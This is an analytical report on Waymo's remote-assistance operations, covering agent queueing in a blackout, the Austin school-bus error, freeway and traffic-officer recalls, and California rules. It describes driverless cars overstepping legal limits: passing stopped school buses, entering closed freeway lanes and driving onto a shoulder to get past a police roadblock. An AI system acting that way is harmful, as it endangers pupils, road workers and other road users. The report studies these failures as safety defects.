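The formula also assumes that cars never withdraw a request while waiting for an agent. According to Waymo, many cars do this on an ordinary day, but those at dark signals wait for an answer. This could overload a team even if the cars asked no more often than usual. Suppose cars send 1,500 requests an hour and normally withdraw 60% of them before an agent takes them. The 20 agents then have 600 an hour to answer. If the cars stop withdrawing requests, the agents have 1,500 to answer, 300 more than they can manage.

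### Why an outage breaks the model

Erlang C assumes that requests are independent. This is roughly true on a normal day, because whether a car in one district needs help with traffic cones has almost nothing to do with whether a car across town needs help. But when a substation fails, hundreds of cars may reach dark signals and send requests within minutes of each other, all because of the same outage.

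The average rate is then a poor predictor of the wait. Suppose the team of 20 still gets 600 requests an hour, but they come in groups of 100, one group every ten minutes, and each request takes exactly one minute to answer. The team can answer 20 at once, so the other 80 cars wait, the last 20 of them for four minutes. The mean wait is two minutes instead of 0.02 seconds, although the agents are still idle half the time.

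Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied how to staff a remote support centre when tasks arrive in such batches. They mostly had in mind batches that come from a single car's request. A car that expects trouble would send its data ahead, software would simulate several ways the scene could develop, and different people would say what the car should do in each. But they describe batches as very rapid bursts and say that their results also apply to bursty arrivals, which are closer to what happens in a blackout.

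In the analysis, a support centre can aim to have enough free agents for at least part of each batch of tasks or for the whole batch. In a blackout, each task belongs to a different car, so only the second target keeps every car from waiting.

Daw and colleagues let the number of agents grow in proportion to the size of the batches. If groups of 100 cars become groups of 1,000, a company needs ten times as many agents to keep waits the same. The number of agents can grow much more slowly when requests are independent. With ten times as many requests as in the first row of the table, about 130 agents, rather than 200, would keep the share that wait below 0.4%.

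All three researchers also contributed to *Beyond safety drivers* (Hampshire, Bao and colleagues, 2020), which estimates how many remote staff American cities would need if 10% of vehicles were driverless. It assumes one request per 11,000 miles and ten minutes for each request. New York would need 103 people at peak times if requests arrived independently, 111 if they were bursty (tending to arrive in clusters) and 122 if they were highly bursty. For Phoenix the figures are 43, 47 and 54. Highly bursty requests would therefore require 18% more staff than independent ones in New York and 26% more in Phoenix, where the smaller team has less slack to absorb a cluster.

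Even the largest of these teams would be far too small for a city-wide outage. If each request takes ten minutes, 122 people can answer 732 an hour. If 5,000 cars in New York asked at once, the last would wait almost seven hours. Hampshire and colleagues rejected having one agent per active vehicle because they thought it highly unlikely that all vehicles would need help at the same time. That is reasonable for an ordinary rush hour, but a blackout is one of the few events that could make a large share of a fleet ask at once.

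They also considered two ways of treating a request that arrives when every agent is busy. In one model it joins a queue, as at Waymo. In the other it leaves the system at once. The second model would suit a car that does something else when no agent is free, such as pulling over, though the car would need somewhere safe to stop.

Goodall compares ordinary and simultaneous demand for help on a national scale. He assumes that every vehicle in the United States is driverless and needs five minutes of help once per 397 hours of operation, the rate at which Waymo's test cars disengaged their automated systems in California in 2018. On these assumptions, 19,072 operators working in shifts could support the whole country. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston alone at any moment, and if they all needed a remote driver at once, the national workforce would be far too small.

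His scenario is a government lockdown that stops the software from driving, so a person would have to drive each car for its whole trip. A confirmation check takes much less of an operator's time, and the length of the task matters as much as the number of cars. If all 19,072 operators were on duty and each Boston car needed only one five-minute answer, they could answer every car in about 40 minutes.

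### When waiting cars create more requests

A car that waits at a junction may block others, and some of those may ask for help too. Suppose each request, whether original or follow-on, leads to *r* further requests on average. Then 1,000 original requests become 1,000/(1 − *r*) in total, or 1,250 if *r* is 0.2. The team of 20 has a utilisation of 83% with 1,000 requests, but with 1,250 its queue keeps growing.

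The value of *r* probably rises as waits get longer, because a car stopped at the line for ten minutes blocks more traffic than one stopped for ten seconds. If *r* reaches 1, the number of requests keeps growing until most cars in the area are already waiting.

Daw and colleagues describe two processes that produce bursts. In one, an outside event sets off many arrivals. In the other, called "self-exciting", each arrival makes another more likely soon afterwards. A blackout could involve both, first when the signals fail and then when waiting cars hold up others.

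There is some evidence of such blocking on 20 December. A quarter of the 42 incidents in the city's records involved more than one driverless car, according to SFMTA. A resident of the Mission District told Fortune that five Waymo cars were crowding the junction outside his home. But neither account shows whether the cars at the back had sent their own requests or were just stuck.

In his commentary on the blackout, Bryant Walker Smith said he had seen inadequate systems across the industry for managing requests, including how companies assess, rank and assign them to staff. When requests exceed capacity, he wrote, a poor system could create "spiraling delays" worse than the shortage of agents alone would cause. He labelled this speculation, and Waymo has not published the information needed to test it.

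When ten Waymo cars are lined up at a junction where the traffic signals are dark, answering the front car first lets it cross and the next one move up. The car at the back can't use an answer yet, and by the time it reaches the junction, the traffic has changed and it may have to send another request. *Triage*, which means ranking cases by urgency rather than by order of arrival, would put the front car first. It would also give priority to a car blocking an ambulance.

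Wasted answers reduce the team's capacity. If one answer in three goes out of date before the car can use it, 20 agents who give 1,200 answers an hour produce only 800 useful ones. A surge of 1,000 requests an hour, which the team could otherwise handle, then creates a growing backlog. Smith also raised the possibility that the cars rejected all the agents' suggestions. A rejected answer also takes up an agent's time without freeing the car.

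SFCTA's account of the March hearing leaves it unclear whether Waymo's triage system ranks the cars' individual requests or only larger incidents, such as a blocked fire engine.

### Does the number of requests explain the backlog?

Although Waymo has not published the number of requests, its other figures allow a rough test, which rests on four assumptions:

- About 70 agents were on duty, as in February 2026.
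- Each answer took one minute.
- Each of the 7,000 dark-signal crossings needed exactly one check.
- The agents had no other work.

The third assumption is probably much too high, since Waymo says its cars ask only in some cases. The fourth is certainly too favorable to Waymo, because the same agents were also serving cars in other cities.

On these assumptions, the checks amount to 7,000 minutes of work, which all 70 agents working together could finish in 100 minutes. If the checks had been spread evenly from noon to 11 pm, they would have kept about 11 agents busy. The day's total alone therefore cannot explain the backlog.

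However, the requests came unevenly, and Waymo described a "concentrated spike". If half of them came in the hour after 5 pm, the team would have had 3,500 to answer and could have answered 4,200. The team would have had little spare capacity, but waits should still have been short. If each answer had taken two minutes instead of one, the team could have answered only 2,100 in that hour, and a large queue would have formed.

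If each car can have only one open request, the queue could also never have exceeded 829, the number of cars that drove in the affected area. If all of them had asked at the same moment and each answer had taken one minute, 70 agents would have reached the last car in about 12 minutes. With only 20 agents free for San Francisco, it would have taken about 40 minutes, or about two hours if each answer had taken three minutes.

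So a surge in requests alone can explain waits of a few minutes, but not long ones. The most likely explanations for long waits are that few agents were free, that answers took several minutes, or that cars had to ask repeatedly because they were stuck behind each other. Smith's suggestion about poor triage is a version of the last explanation. A car could also have stood at a junction for an hour mostly because of traffic, and waited for an agent for only a short part of that time.

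### Ways to shorten the queue

#### More staff

Supervisor Myrna Melgar told KQED that Waymo's support infrastructure was "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for disasters, as one would expect from the waiting-line model. According to The Voice of San Francisco, her colleague Bilal Mahmood said the company must be able to "flex to a much larger workforce in emergencies".

In the example with 1,800 requests an hour, doubling the team to 40 would reduce the share that wait to about 6%. But on an ordinary day with 600 requests an hour, those 40 agents would be idle three-quarters of the time, so a company would rather call in the second 20 only when it needs them. They need to log on quickly, because after half an hour 300 cars would already be waiting, and the enlarged team would need another half an hour to clear the backlog.

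The queue can also get longer if a company assigns several people to each request so they can check each other. Both papers on remote staffing discuss this approach, because a group is more likely to be right than one person. With three people per request, 600 requests an hour become 1,800 tasks, which overloads the team of 20.

#### One answer for many cars

The opposite approach is to use one person's answer for several cars. If an agent confirms that a signal has no power, the next car to reach it does not need to ask. If an average of 20 Waymo cars crossed each dead signal during an outage, sharing answers would cut 7,000 checks to 350.

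Only some answers are suitable for sharing. Every car could use the answer that a signal is dead, but each would have to judge for itself whether it is safe to cross. Shared answers also need an expiry time, because the power may come back. Sharing would also spread mistakes, so one agent who mistook a red light hidden by glare for a dead one could mislead 20 cars.

Waymo's outage update extends this idea to a whole region at once. Sharing answers junction by junction would be slower but more precise.

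#### Fewer checks

As the queue grows, a company can also make its cars ask less often by having them ask only when their chance of error is higher. In the example, cutting requests from 1,800 an hour to 1,080 would keep the queue from growing without limit and bring the mean wait to 17 seconds. This could take effect within minutes, unlike adding staff.

With fewer checks, the cars would cross some junctions without confirmation from an agent. If the software can correctly rank how uncertain it is in each situation, it can drop the least useful 40% of its checks with little loss of safety. Otherwise, it will drop some checks in which an agent would have prevented a crash.

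#### Early withdrawal

Philip Koopman told Fortune that the jams were an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He said they did not appear to be a software failure in the cars. He thought the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. He also asked what would happen after an earthquake, when thousands of stopped driverless cars might block the roads.

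Koopman is right that a company can run out of agents even if every car follows its instructions perfectly. But software and management are harder to separate than his phrase suggests, because the software affects how many agents the company needs.

Withdrawing the fleet early stops new trips, but the number of requests still depends on where the cars go. If 800 cars each cross five dark junctions on the way to a depot and ask at every one, they send 4,000 requests, which would take a team of 20 more than three hours to answer. If each car instead crosses one junction and parks, the team would need 40 minutes to answer 800 requests. Parking nearby is therefore better at first if there is enough kerb space, and the cars can return to the depot later in small groups.

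Withdrawing cars on a false alarm also leaves people without rides. Waymo's cars had coped with dark signals for about five hours before the surge, so a rule that suspended service at the first dark signal would have halted rides all afternoon. It would be more practical to base the decision on how long agents take to answer. If the mean wait rises from a few seconds to a minute, the team is already close to its limit, and a company that waits for more evidence may soon have hundreds of cars in the queue.

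### The gridlock of 4 July 2026

Many Waymo cars again had trouble at the same time after San Francisco's Independence Day fireworks, but there is no evidence that a shortage of agents was the cause. SlashGear counted about a dozen cars, which may be too low, since ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) and The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) both reported dozens. ABC7 placed them in the Presidio, a large park near the Golden Gate Bridge.

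Waymo blamed extreme traffic congestion, according to NBC Palm Springs (2026). Neither Waymo nor any of these news reports mentioned a backlog of requests. Some cars probably asked for help that night, but a prompt answer would not have got those with empty batteries moving again.

One incident does resemble the feedback described above. A disabled Waymo stopped at Lake and Arguello streets, and other Waymos lined up behind it instead of driving around it, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). Traffic backed up behind them far into the Presidio. A resident said drivers slowly realised the Waymos weren't moving and overtook them one by one.

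An agent might have helped by suggesting a path around the disabled car. The cars behind it may have classified it as ordinary traffic and sent no request. They may also have sent a request and waited, or received an answer they could not use. The cars' request records would show which of these happened. KQED reported that Mahmood has submitted a letter of inquiry about the breakdown.

The limit that night seems to have been the number of people who could go to the cars. Waymo sent its roadside staff, and tow trucks removed some of the vehicles. The same queueing arithmetic applies to these crews, but each job takes much longer than answering a question. If three crews need half an hour per car, they clear 12 cars in two hours and 36 in six.

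## What happens when the answer is wrong or the question is never asked?

In Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, a waiting Waymo car illegally passed a school bus because an agent answered its question incorrectly. Later that year, one Waymo car started moving after a police officer had told it to stop, and others drove into closed freeway lanes. No public account of those later cases mentions a request for help.

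### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 that morning, a westbound school bus had stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms, the folding signs on the driver's side, were out. The Waymo car, which was empty, was coming the other way. The road has no divider there, and Texas law requires drivers approaching a bus that displays these signals to stop and stay stopped.

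According to the NTSB's preliminary account, which draws on video evidence, the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. After stopping, the Waymo sent the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed on the Waymo's right, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and so did the car behind it. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, and there was no crash.

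The NTSB released these findings on 3 March 2026 and warned that they may change. It has not yet determined a probable cause. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reported that the passing cars prompted the Waymo to ask. The NTSB wrote that the Waymo asked after it stopped, but did not say whether the three cars had already passed or whether they influenced the software.

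### How the check undid a correct stop

The car was doing what the law required before it asked. Asking made a new kind of mistake possible, because one of the two answers could release the car from its stop.

The two possible wrong answers also have very different consequences. The wrong "No" sent an empty car past a bus that was loading children, whereas a wrong "Yes" would have kept the car standing a little longer than necessary. Software that gives both answers the same weight does not account for this difference.

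A safer design would treat the answer as evidence and combine it with what the car already believes. Let *q* be the chance, before the car asks, that the bus's signals are on, and let *m* be the chance that an agent answers wrongly. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is

*qm* / (*qm* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *m*))

Suppose agents are wrong 5% of the time and the car estimates a 50% chance that moving would be a mistake. A "No" reduces that chance to 5%. If a wrong move is as bad as 10,000 seconds of delay and the bus will leave within a minute, as in the earlier example, the car should move only when the chance is below 60/10,000, or 0.6%. It should therefore stay where it is, even after the "No". A single "No" would justify moving only if the car's estimate before asking was about 10% or less.

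If a second agent also answered "No", the chance would fall to about 0.3%. That assumes the agents make mistakes independently, which is doubtful when both see the same pictures. To limit the extra work, a company could require a second opinion only when the first answer would release a car from a legally required stop.

Nobody outside Waymo knows how the car in Austin used the agent's answer. The car may not have recognised the stop arms, in which case it needs better detection. If it did recognise them but gave the agent's answer more weight, Waymo needs to change how the software combines such answers with what the car detects.

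### Why the agent may have answered "No"

The agent may have had a poor view. The bus and the Waymo were facing opposite directions with other lanes between them, and the three cars that passed the bus used those lanes. A brief glance can also miss flashing lights by falling between flashes. The weather was clear, but the sun had been up for only about half an hour and the car was facing east, so glare is possible, though the NTSB does not mention it. Investigators could check these explanations by watching the video as the agent received it, with the same quality and delay.

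The wording of the prompt may also have contributed. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so a "No" could mean that the vehicle is something else or that it is a school bus with its signals off. "Signals" is also ambiguous, because an agent might take it to mean the bus's indicators and not count the stop arm.

The prompt also doesn't mention what the car will do with the answer. An agent asked whether the car may drive past the bus might have looked for children and stop arms before replying. But the agent would need to know the local law to answer that question, while they could answer a question about lights just by looking. Waymo's check at dark signals is closer to a question about what the car may do.

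By the time the agent answered, four cars had passed the bus, and an agent might reasonably have inferred from this that the bus was not loading. Other drivers' behaviour is often useful evidence, for instance about whether a traffic signal has failed, but it is less reliable around school buses. Drivers illegally pass these buses often enough that Austin's carry cameras to catch offenders. Shepardson's report implies that the passing cars also made the software less certain of its reading. If so, the same misleading evidence may have affected both the car and the person checking it.

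Time pressure is harder to assess because the NTSB does not say how long the agent took to answer. Waymo judges its agents partly on handling time, which could encourage them to rush. A target for quick answers is a poor fit for a question about a school bus, because the bus will soon leave anyway.

In visual search experiments, people miss a target more often when it is rare, a result that matters for airport baggage screeners. If most of the buses that agents see have their lights off, agents may be prone to overlook the few with lights on, and the opposite error should be more likely if most have them on. Waymo has not published the proportions.

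Automation bias, the well-known tendency to accept what a machine suggests, does not obviously explain what happened in Austin. The car had stopped, and its prompt mentioned a school bus with active signals, so an agent inclined to agree with it would probably have answered "Yes".

Studies of drivers taking over from automated systems have found that people need time to understand a scene they join partway through. The agent may not have seen the bus slow down and switch on its lights, although the screen lets agents rewind. Most of this research is about pilots, drivers and people who view X-ray images. It can suggest what the NTSB should examine, but it can't explain why one agent gave a particular answer.

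The agent was in Novi, Michigan, so the mistake had nothing to do with Waymo's use of agents in the Philippines. A single case cannot show whether agents in the Philippines or the United States make more mistakes.

### The earlier school-bus violations

Before the January case, the Austin school district had already recorded 19 violations since the start of the 2025–26 school year, according to The Robot Report. In one, a Waymo passed a bus while a pupil who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Public schools in Atlanta recorded six more, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

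Waymo gave a cause for many of these violations in its December 2025 recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Waymo designs its cars to keep out of the way of what it calls priority vehicles, which include public and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' behavior. Afterward, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way.

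In these cases, the car was already yielding to the bus, but the software wrongly ranked a reason to move above the duty to stay. It may not have registered any uncertainty that would have triggered a question to a human agent. Waymo's filing does not mention remote assistance, so it is unclear from the filing whether an agent was involved in any of the 12 citations that Waymo links to this defect. But as Waymo describes it, the defect could make a car pass a bus without any mistake by an agent.

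The first known case came on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. Waymo found it through its own monitoring. Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes keeping out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Every affected car had the correction by the time Waymo decided on a recall on 2 December. The company reported no collisions related to the defect.

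The Austin district had doubts about the correction. According to Shepardson, five of the violations there happened in November, after Waymo had issued an update. Waymo updated its cars gradually, so some of the five may have involved cars still without the new software. The district had asked Waymo to stop operating around its schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the cars obeyed the law, but Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed its recent fixes were sufficient.

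A gradual rollout cannot explain the 12 January case, which happened eight weeks after the last car received the correction. The correction also addressed a different problem. In January the car had stopped and was waiting, and it moved after an agent answered that there were no active signals. Software that prioritizes staying put over clearing the way offers little protection if it no longer registers a reason to stay.

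By then, NHTSA had already asked Waymo about remote assistance in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter of 3 December. It told Waymo to describe the agents' role at stopped school buses and the criteria by which either the software or an agent decides that a car may proceed. It also requested the time at which each car without a safety driver had asked for help, any video of an agent's involvement, and an explanation of how Waymo changes the agents' interface. Complete responses would show how many of the violations up to that date followed a wrong answer from an agent and how many happened when the car had not asked for help.

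### Did the school-bus recall work?

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA said it had opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall had fixed the defect. Most of the incidents under review occurred after Waymo said it had updated every affected car, according to Reuters. NHTSA will also try to identify what caused the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

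Footage from a school bus camera doesn't show whether a Waymo passed because of its own ranking error or because an agent gave a wrong answer, so the later incidents don't necessarily mean that the original correction failed. If most of them involved wrong answers, the software correction may have worked while the confirmation check remained a weak point. If the cars kept moving without asking, the correction was inadequate. The time of each request and the agent's reply would show which happened.

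Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Schools were closed for part of those eight months, and a citation depends on someone recording the violation. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that most reports came from Austin because buses there carry cameras, while those from Atlanta relied on people who happened to see a violation. If Austin's cameras worked throughout the spring and autumn terms, the lack of citations there is good evidence of improvement, but it is weaker evidence for cities without cameras.

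Koopman, writing near the start of the NTSB's investigation, had already counted two failed fixes. His back-of-the-envelope estimate suggested that Waymo's cars might break school-bus rules about ten times as often as human drivers. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses, but the filing doesn't give the figures. Many people do pass them, as five other vehicles did on East Oltorf Street, but what happened at one stop can't show whether human drivers or Waymo's cars do it more often.

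Koopman also warns against guessing the root cause before the NTSB finishes its investigation, which he expected to take 12 to 24 months. A wrong guess could lead a company to retrain agents when the prompt was the problem, or to rewrite the prompt when agents had never received a clear picture.

### The car that lost sight of an officer

On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car approached a junction where police were directing traffic by hand, and it stopped when an officer signalled it to. According to AutoSpies' summary of Waymo's recall filing, cross traffic then briefly hid the officer from the car, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward. It collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

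Waymo says that its car followed an officer's directions and that the officer was then "temporarily obstructed", according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A human driver would usually remember the officer's instruction after a van had blocked the view. The car seems to have behaved as though the instruction lapsed when the officer disappeared. Alternatively, the software may still have had the instruction on record but given more weight to the apparently empty junction. Waymo's public explanation does not make clear which happened.

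Neither article mentions a request for help. If the software classified the junction as clear, it may have estimated a low chance of error and therefore not requested help.

An agent might have prevented this crash. The live picture would have shown the same empty junction, but the agent could have rewound the video and seen the officer's signal. Waymo could also make the car ask whenever an officer who has given it an instruction disappears from view, even if the road looks clear. Staying put would often be better, because passing traffic usually blocks the view for only a few seconds. If the officer did not reappear, asking would help, since the officer might have left the junction.

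Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, raises further difficulties, such as a person directing traffic who is not a police officer or who sends the car towards a road it is not allowed to use. Remote agents could help with the second problem by finding another route, but they may be no better than the car at judging from video whether a stranger in a reflective jacket has the authority to wave traffic through a red light.

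Waymo began sending out a correction in mid-September, about four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November. On 19 November it filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet. AutoSpies attributes the timing partly to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how driverless taxis should handle manual traffic control.

### Into closed freeway lanes

Waymo filed a second recall the same day because its cars had been entering closed freeway lanes, a problem that had started months earlier. In a filing from the summer, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described 13 entries into freeway construction zones. Six were in Phoenix in April, when cars drove past ramp closure signs. The other seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between cones marking a closed lane.

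Waymo said its software failed to recognise the construction zone in some cases and gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards in others. Neither cause would necessarily make the software uncertain. It can't ask about a closure it hasn't recognised, and if its priorities are wrong, it may rate entering the closed lane as the safer choice with high confidence.

A passenger's account in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* fits this. Elliot Slade told CBS News that his car sped up in May amid construction signs and flashing lights. Police chased it, and it eventually left the freeway. His account cannot show what the software had detected, but a car waiting for advice would be expected to slow down.

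Waymo does not say in the filing whether any of the 13 cars asked for help. The remedy includes software that recognises construction zones better and slows the car in them, along with changes to "enable more Remote Assistance capability" after a car has entered one. Waymo does not explain what the remote agents can now do. They might be able to guide a car out safely, but only after it has entered the zone by mistake.

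Asking beforehand is also harder on a freeway than at a dark signal, where the car can wait at the line. At 65 mph, a car travels about 290 metres while waiting ten seconds for an answer, and it may have passed the cones by then. To use an agent's advice, it would have to notice the closure from far away or slow down while it waited, and stopping in a live freeway lane is dangerous. Sending cars information about planned closures before the trip is more practical, and Waymo's summer remedy included changes of this kind.

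Waymo's cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and all affected cars had the new software by 29 June, but entries into closed lanes continued. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo said none of the 11 caused a collision or an injury.

The day after the last three, a Waymo tried to overtake a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic. California's highway patrol uses the manoeuvre to clear debris or protect an accident scene. The Waymo went briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it. Hogan didn't know the procedure when he met his first rolling roadblock and recalls being confused, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police because a police car was swerving in front of him with its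 lights on. Slowing down when police behave unexpectedly would also give a driverless car time to ask a human.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Its spokesperson called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. On 18 November Waymo halted freeway driving throughout the United States. The closed-lane recall, like the one for manual traffic control, covers 4,488 vehicles. Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways as an interim remedy while it works on a permanent one.

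The articles on this recall in AutoSpies and The Straits Times do not mention remote agents. Some of the 11 cars may have asked one and received a wrong answer, as in Austin. Waymo's explanation for the spring entries makes it more likely that the cars drove in without asking, but the autumn entries may have had other causes.

Waymo says its cars do better than comparable human drivers and greatly reduce injury crashes. The closed-lane and school-bus incidents do not contradict this, since Waymo reported no collisions in the recalled cases. But a crash rate is a poor guide to behaviour in construction zones, because a car can enter one 11 times without hitting anyone, and workers who believe the lane is closed may not be watching for traffic.

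### When the car detects the danger

A car may also detect a problem but respond too weakly. Waymo reported a fault of this kind to the regulator in the flood recall (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). On faster roads, its cars sometimes slowed but did not stop after detecting a flooded lane they might be unable to cross.

Asking an agent about a flooded lane would help only if the car stopped to wait for the answer. If it kept moving slowly towards the water, it could get there before the agent replied. A firm rule to stop is therefore more useful here than a question, and an agent can then suggest a way round.

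### Better answers or more questions

The failure in Austin and the failures on the freeways need different remedies. An invented example shows the limits of each remedy. Suppose the car's own plan is dangerously wrong in 100 situations. The car asks for help in 60 of them, and agents catch four out of five of those mistakes, preventing 48 errors. The other 52 errors remain, 40 because the car never asked and 12 because the agent missed the problem.

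| Change | Errors without a question | Errors after a wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 12 | 52 |
| Agents miss half as many | 40 | 6 | 46 |
| Agents never miss one | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Cars ask in 80 of the 100 situations | 20 | 16 | 36 |

On these figures, 40 errors would remain even if agents answered every question correctly, because better training and clearer prompts have no effect when a car doesn't request confirmation. Having the cars request confirmation more often would prevent more errors than perfecting the answers.

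The table leaves out mistakes like the one in Austin, where the car correctly stayed stopped until an agent's wrong answer released it. Suppose that asking more often also produces 1,000 extra questions from cars that have correctly stopped, and agents wrongly release the car in 1% of those cases. That adds ten errors, offsetting most of the 16 that the additional questions prevent. A company therefore needs to choose which questions to add, and to make it harder for a single answer to override a correct stop.

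The two failures also leave different evidence. Waymo logs every interaction with an agent, so after a wrong answer it has the prompt, the reply and the video, and can retrain the agent or reword the question. If the car never asks, there is no such log, and someone has to find the mistake in its driving records or see it happen. Waymo's monitoring caught the first school-bus case in September 2025, before anyone had issued a citation. The highway patrol's encounter in November 2026 happened in front of police officers, who had to stop the car themselves.

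## What does the law require of remote assistance?

Since July 2026, California has required companies that run driverless cars to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. It sets no such deadline for responding to requests from the cars themselves. A law the governor signed in September 2026 comes closer to setting one, but it doesn't take effect until July 2028. US federal law has no specific rules for remote assistance, while Germany's road traffic law includes something close to a confirmation check.

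### Two state agencies and the cities

A company needs permission from two state agencies to run driverless taxis in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may drive on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry passengers, and a company must get the DMV's permit first, as the commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles Deployment* (2024) explains. Zoox and an industry association argued that the commission was exceeding its role by asking about matters other than passenger safety. The commission rejected this argument and requires reports on stopped cars even when they are empty, because a passenger may be waiting for one.

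Cities have little power over driverless cars. Their police can give a company a notice of noncompliance when one of its cars breaks a traffic rule, and the company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer saw a clear danger. But the notice carries no set penalty, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), and the police don't have to send the DMV a copy. The DMV therefore relies on companies to forward the notices they receive.

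Until April 2026 the DMV could formally sanction a company only by suspending or revoking its permit. When Cruise's cars blocked streets and emergency crews in August 2023, the department had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the company's fleet. It can now restrict a company's fleet size, hours, area or types of road, and in November it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

### Thirty seconds to answer an official

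The legislature passed AB 1777 in 2024, after San Francisco's public safety officials raised concerns about driverless cars. The law's main requirements are in section 38751 of the Vehicle Code, reproduced by FindLaw, and have applied since 1 July 2026. A company must run a free telephone line for emergency officials whenever its driverless cars are on public roads. A remote operator with "situational awareness" of all those cars must answer within 30 seconds. Each car must also have a voice link that lets a nearby official reach an operator within 30 seconds.

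The operator must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. If a company cannot certify that it meets these requirements, the DMV may not renew its permit or let it expand its operational design domain.

The 30-second limit covers only how quickly a company picks up the call. A company could answer at once, then put the dispatcher on hold, as happened for 53 minutes during the blackout, and arguably still meet the deadline. The limit could also make cars wait longer for help. Waymo's Event Response Team both talks to the police and takes the hardest requests from cars, so moving agents to the telephone in a crisis would leave fewer to answer the cars. If cars then waited longer at junctions, officials would call more often.

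Officials can also send an "emergency geofencing message", which tells a company to keep its cars out of an area and remove any already there. The company has two minutes to direct its fleet to comply. Under this rule, Waymo would have had to act on the city's first warning about the Chinatown fire by 5:34 pm, nine minutes before a dispatcher called about the car blocking Grant Avenue.

However, the two-minute limit applies to sending the instruction, and section 38751 doesn't say how soon the last car must be gone. A car waiting for confirmation at a dark signal might need an agent's answer before it can leave. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that a company whose cars violate a restricted area may face permit restrictions or suspension, depending on the circumstances.

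### Rules for the people who help

The DMV adopted its new rules on 28 April 2026, about 20 months after its first draft. Some took effect at once and others later. The rules distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants, the DMV's term for people like Waymo's agents. The department based both definitions on J3016 after industry comments.

Remote drivers need an individual permit, a licence for the type of vehicle they drive, and a record free of certain violations. Companies must tell the DMV which driving tasks remote drivers may perform and in what circumstances. Remote assistants need a valid driving licence and training for their work, but no individual permit. They must be able to immobilise a car, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from first responders. The DMV's announcement mentions "permitting and training requirements for remote drivers and assistants",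 which could suggest that both groups need permits.

The California DMV had originally proposed permits for remote assistants too. It dropped the idea because an assistant only gives guidance and the car keeps continuous control, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. It also thought individual permits would be a needless burden in a job with high turnover. The first reason is weaker for confirmation checks than for most advice. In Austin, the car kept control throughout but moved after an agent gave a wrong answer.

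The DMV told the Assembly's staff that it considers a foreign licence valid, so Waymo's agents in the Philippines can keep answering requests from cars in California without a US licence.

### Which events a company must report

The commission's November 2024 decision created a category called the stoppage event. Its definition mentions outside help, which can be remote guidance, so the category can cover a car that waits for an agent's answer and then drives on by itself.

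Companies must report each stoppage event of two minutes or more individually, including its location and duration, what the car blocked, whether a passenger was inside, and how the stop ended. For stops of 30 seconds or more, they report only fleet-wide figures, such as the median time to resolution and the share of cars that someone had to remove. Reports are due every three months, and the full definition has applied since April 2025.

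Waymo, Cruise and Zoox wanted to report only cars that someone had to retrieve. San Francisco thought it could be useful for companies to report every call for remote assistance, even though many would not indicate a problem. The commission chose a requirement between the two, so the data it requires show how long a car stood still but not when the car asked for help or when an agent answered. Those two times would show how much of a stop was due to a shortage of agents and how much to traffic.

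The DMV's narrower category, "vehicle immobilization", covers a driverless car that stops in an active travel lane, cannot continue, and needs to be retrieved or driven by a human, either at the scene or remotely. More than 96% of the long stops in the blackout ended with the car driving on, so they would not count. The remaining 60 or so might count, unless the car had parked outside a travel lane.

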